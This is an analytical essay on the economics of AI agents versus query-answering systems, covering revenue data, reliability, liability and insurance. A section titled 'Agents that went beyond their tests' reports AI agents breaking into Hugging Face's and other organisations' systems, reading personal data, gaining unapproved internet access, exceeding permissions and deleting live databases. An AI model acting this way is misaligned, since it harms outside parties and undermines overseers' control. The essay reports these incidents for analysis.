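Gwern predicted that buyers would prefer agents because agents deliver results and free the person who would otherwise have to act. The most detailed public evidence of what buyers pay for is in the accounts Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public.

### What the revenue shows

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), about 80% of this came from customers who pay based on how much they use its Claude models. A group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was spending about $900 by September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses using Claude to write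 software and handle office work.

This is strong evidence that businesses find the models worth buying, but it doesn't show how much they value autonomy. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that the same models power Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent and its office agent. The 80% figure describes how customers pay, and customers can also pay by usage for a system that only answers questions.

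InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an article for investors, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue for January to March was about $4.7 billion, a yearly rate of $19 billion, so Claude Code brought in roughly 13% of it. The share for all agents was probably higher, because other companies build coding agents on Claude and pay for it by use.

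Under usage-based pricing, an agent's share of revenue can also overstate its value to users. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot 20 questions that use 1,000 tokens each, then gives an agent one job that uses 2 million. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $0.20 and the job costs $20. The agent brings in 99% of the revenue, even if the programmer would have paid as much for the answers as for the job. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code can quickly become expensive and that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost.

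Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring what they delegate. The September 2025 report classified 77% of businesses' use through Anthropic's programming interface as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half of the use on Anthropic's chat site. But automation in this sense includes tasks such as translating a manual, where the business is still buying an answer.

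In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. As people gain experience, they seem to switch from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when needed, though the difference may instead arise because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom stopped using it.

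Whether agents have made their buyers more profitable is less clear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on profit was 37%, about the same as in the 2025 survey. That yes-or-no measure misses growth in gains at firms that already had some, and profits may take longer than a year to appear. Still, if agents were already far more profitable than chatbots, the share reporting an effect would probably have risen at least a little.

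### Tools for reading and tools for acting

An agent's ability to act depends on the tools people connect to it, and many developers publish these tools in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. A query-answering system could use the first two kinds without becoming an agent.

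Over those 16 months, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of all use. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Some of the growth may therefore come from agents that are only looking up information, because an agent that clicks through a website to find a price uses the same kind of tool as one that places an order.

Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for 42,498 of the tools, and could not see how often anyone's agent called them. This could make a large difference. If each of the other tools were called four times as often as each action tool, action tools would account for only

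65 / (65 + 4 × 35) ≈ 32%

of calls. The direction of the trend is more reliable than its size, unless people's habits changed a great deal over the period.

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also cites an Anthropic analysis that found most agent activity was in software engineering, and a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, where programming used 58% of tokens. Programming suits agents unusually well because a programmer can test the result and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. Demand for coding agents is therefore weak evidence of demand for agents in work without those protections. Most action tools support medium-stakes jobs, though Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

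Agents also help build the tools that expand what they can do. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

### Valuable answers with little revenue

Some of the most valuable AI systems only answer queries. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured. A biologist decides what to do with the predicted shape. Google DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predictions for free, and two of the program's creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

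Weather forecasting is similar. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. Airlines and farmers act on the forecasts and get most of the benefit, so that benefit never appears in an AI company's accounts.

Chat also produces much more value than revenue. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying. If its answers were worth only $5 a month to each user, the total would be $48 billion a year.

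In all three cases, little is lost by leaving the action to a person. One forecast serves millions of people, and a biologist may spend months with a single protein structure. An agent's advantage is greatest when each decision is worth too little to justify anyone's attention, which is the work that Karnofsky's tools handle worst.

### A small error rate over a long job

Agents can do long jobs without help only if they rarely make mistakes that they can't correct. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ:

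| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes leaves only 0.1% of steps with an uncorrected mistake. Repairing them raises its chance of finishing a 100-step job from 37% to 90%, so learning to recover can be as useful as making fewer mistakes.

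METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures reliability by the length of task a model can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours, because its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

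Few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its 80% horizon would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could then do tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability, and tasks of only 14 minutes with 99% reliability. METR's 2025 measurements showed an even larger gap, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

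The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. The 50% horizon is about five times as long, so at that rate a buyer who needs 80% reliability would wait about ten months longer than one who accepts 50%. On the simpler assumption of a constant failure rate, a buyer who needs 99% would wait over two years longer than the one who accepts 50%. These delays are long for a software company but short compared with the time most industries take to reorganise their work.

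The reliability a buyer needs depends on what a failure costs. If a success is worth V, a failure causes a loss of L and each attempt costs c, an agent is worth using when

p > (L + c) / (V + L).

Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $20. If failures are obvious and harmless, the agent has to succeed only 2% of the time to break even. If each failure also does $9,000 of damage, it has to succeed just over 90% of the time. The same model can therefore be worth buying to draft code that somebody will test, but not to pay invoices.

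METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear success criteria, while much paid work has neither feature. The Remote Labor Index tested agents on 240 projects of the kind that freelancers do, including design, video and architecture. In October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5% of them. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to late 2026, but it shows how much more successful agents could be at programming than at other work. In a survey cited by Stein, most of the 306 people who had put agents to work used them for tasks with few steps.

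### Agents that went beyond their tests

Stein lists cases where agents in ordinary use mistakenly deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A model that could only reason might have misled its users, but it couldn't have deleted anything itself.

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during AI laboratories' own research. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its models' other activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

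Anthropic had similar failures. A test environment run by another company was supposed to have no internet access but did, and four Anthropic models entered real organisations' systems without permission. In one case, a model read somebody's personal information. Anthropic blames the faulty set-up and says it found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. Tests of hacking ability are more likely than ordinary jobs to end in a break-in, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a business's own agents would cause one.

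The laboratories responded by stopping some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
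| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The 11-day pause followed a September incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said the pause covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a finished model. On that wording, the models could still have answered questions without tools, so OpenAI treated using tools as more dangerous than answering questions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the models restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI repaired weaknesses and restricted internet access.

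Neither newspaper gives a cost for that pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged "significant costs and delays" to its research from the August measures, and estimated that monitoring its models added 20% to the computation being monitored. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. As a rough estimate, rivals' time horizons would grow by about 14% in that time if they doubled every 4.2 months. OpenAI would have fallen behind by that much only if its own progress had stopped completely. That probably didn't happen, although some research stayed suspended for longer than the pauses.

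Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more expensive, because OpenAI had already trained it. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI could have avoided much of this problem by selling a version without tools. Perhaps it expected too little demand for one, or doubted that it could stop customers from adding tools themselves, as Tallinn's "master" program would.

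The repairs may also be incomplete. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its product safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

### Liability, insurance and human oversight

Legal liability can make autonomy more expensive, because a company may have to pay for the harm its agents do. Companies can also be liable for bad answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The chatbot only answered questions, so a company can't avoid liability by leaving the action to its customers. But a customer who has to act may notice the mistake first, and a single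 wrong answer usually does less damage than a mistake by an agent with access to a company's bank account.

The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective program will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules don't cover a business's purely financial losses, so contracts will still determine who pays for many of an agent's mistakes.

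The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act requires that a person be able to understand, override and stop the system, but does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could therefore comply by employing people to supervise its agents. In New York, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, whether their models act autonomously or only answer queries.

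AI companies warn investors about these costs. The first risk listed in Anthropic's filing is that its models may misbehave, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed" (quoted in Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026). The filing also mentions product liability (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay. A more concrete cost may come from the US Federal Trade Commission, which in October demanded information about the safety of Anthropic's products.

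Insurance would turn an uncertain loss into a regular payment, but AI agents are awkward to insure because many can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects ten claims, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, more than 20 claims will arrive in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If all the firms use the same model and a fault affects them all at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Stein warns that many agents share the same underlying models. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to their liability policies that exclude claims involving generative AI. A firm whose policy contains such an exclusion has to bear the risk itself or buy separate cover.

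*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on its safety test results. The agent takes three kinds of test, and its worst result determines how large a contract it may accept. An agent that qualifies for level 4 on two tests and level 1 on the third can take only level 1 contracts. Its certificate loses force over time unless the agent passes the tests again. The scheme would give insurers a basis for setting prices, but it is untested and works only for jobs whose results a program can check. Baxi proves that it limits an agent's total contractual penalties, but this does not limit the damage the agent could do to someone outside the contract, as Hugging Face was.

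### Whether the costs reverse the ranking or delay it

The costs of failure could eventually make query-answering systems the better purchase if they grow faster than the benefits of autonomy. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra because the model was more capable, so this is a realistic possibility. Suppose an agent's work is worth $100 per job before failures, which cost $20, and a query-answering system is worth $60 after its own negligible failures. Each new generation increases the benefits of both by half but doubles the cost of the agent's failures:

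| Generation | Agent's benefit | Cost of its failures | Agent's net value | Query-answering system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | $100 | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| First | $150 | $40 | $110 | $90 |
| Second | $225 | $80 | $145 | $135 |
| Third | $338 | $160 | $178 | $203 |

By the third generation, the agent has lost its lead. If the cost of failures also grew by only half with each generation, the agent would keep its lead indefinitely. No one has measured these growth rates, and a few months of incidents are too little evidence to estimate them.

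The evidence so far fits a delay better. OpenAI restarted training within weeks, and its repairs should make later accidents less likely. If quality-adjusted AI prices keep falling by 40% a year, as Zhu estimated, they will offset a 20% surcharge for monitoring in a little over four months. The surcharge could still hurt developers in the meantime. Computing costs took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so adding 20% to the whole bill would take another 11% of revenue. That equals its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, although monitoring would apply to only part of the bill.

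Buyers didn't abandon agents after the incidents either. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, when the break-ins became public. Growth was slower than before, but the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to problems with some Claude models and stronger competition from OpenAI (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it is cautious alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's decision to press ahead, and thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Genewein and colleagues add that if AI makes most mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. This resembles Gwern's prediction that a world restricted to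 tools would be unstable.

A purchase can be good for the buyer and bad overall when other people bear the cost of failure. Suppose an agent is worth $30 per job to a firm and a query-answering system is worth $20. Once in 100,000 jobs, the agent does $2 million of damage to an outsider, an average of $20 per job. Counting that damage, the agent is worth only $10 per job, but a firm that never has to pay for the damage will still choose it. If the law made the firm pay in full, it would choose the query-answering system. For jobs like this one, the firm's choice depends on who has to pay for the damage as well as on how reliable agents become.
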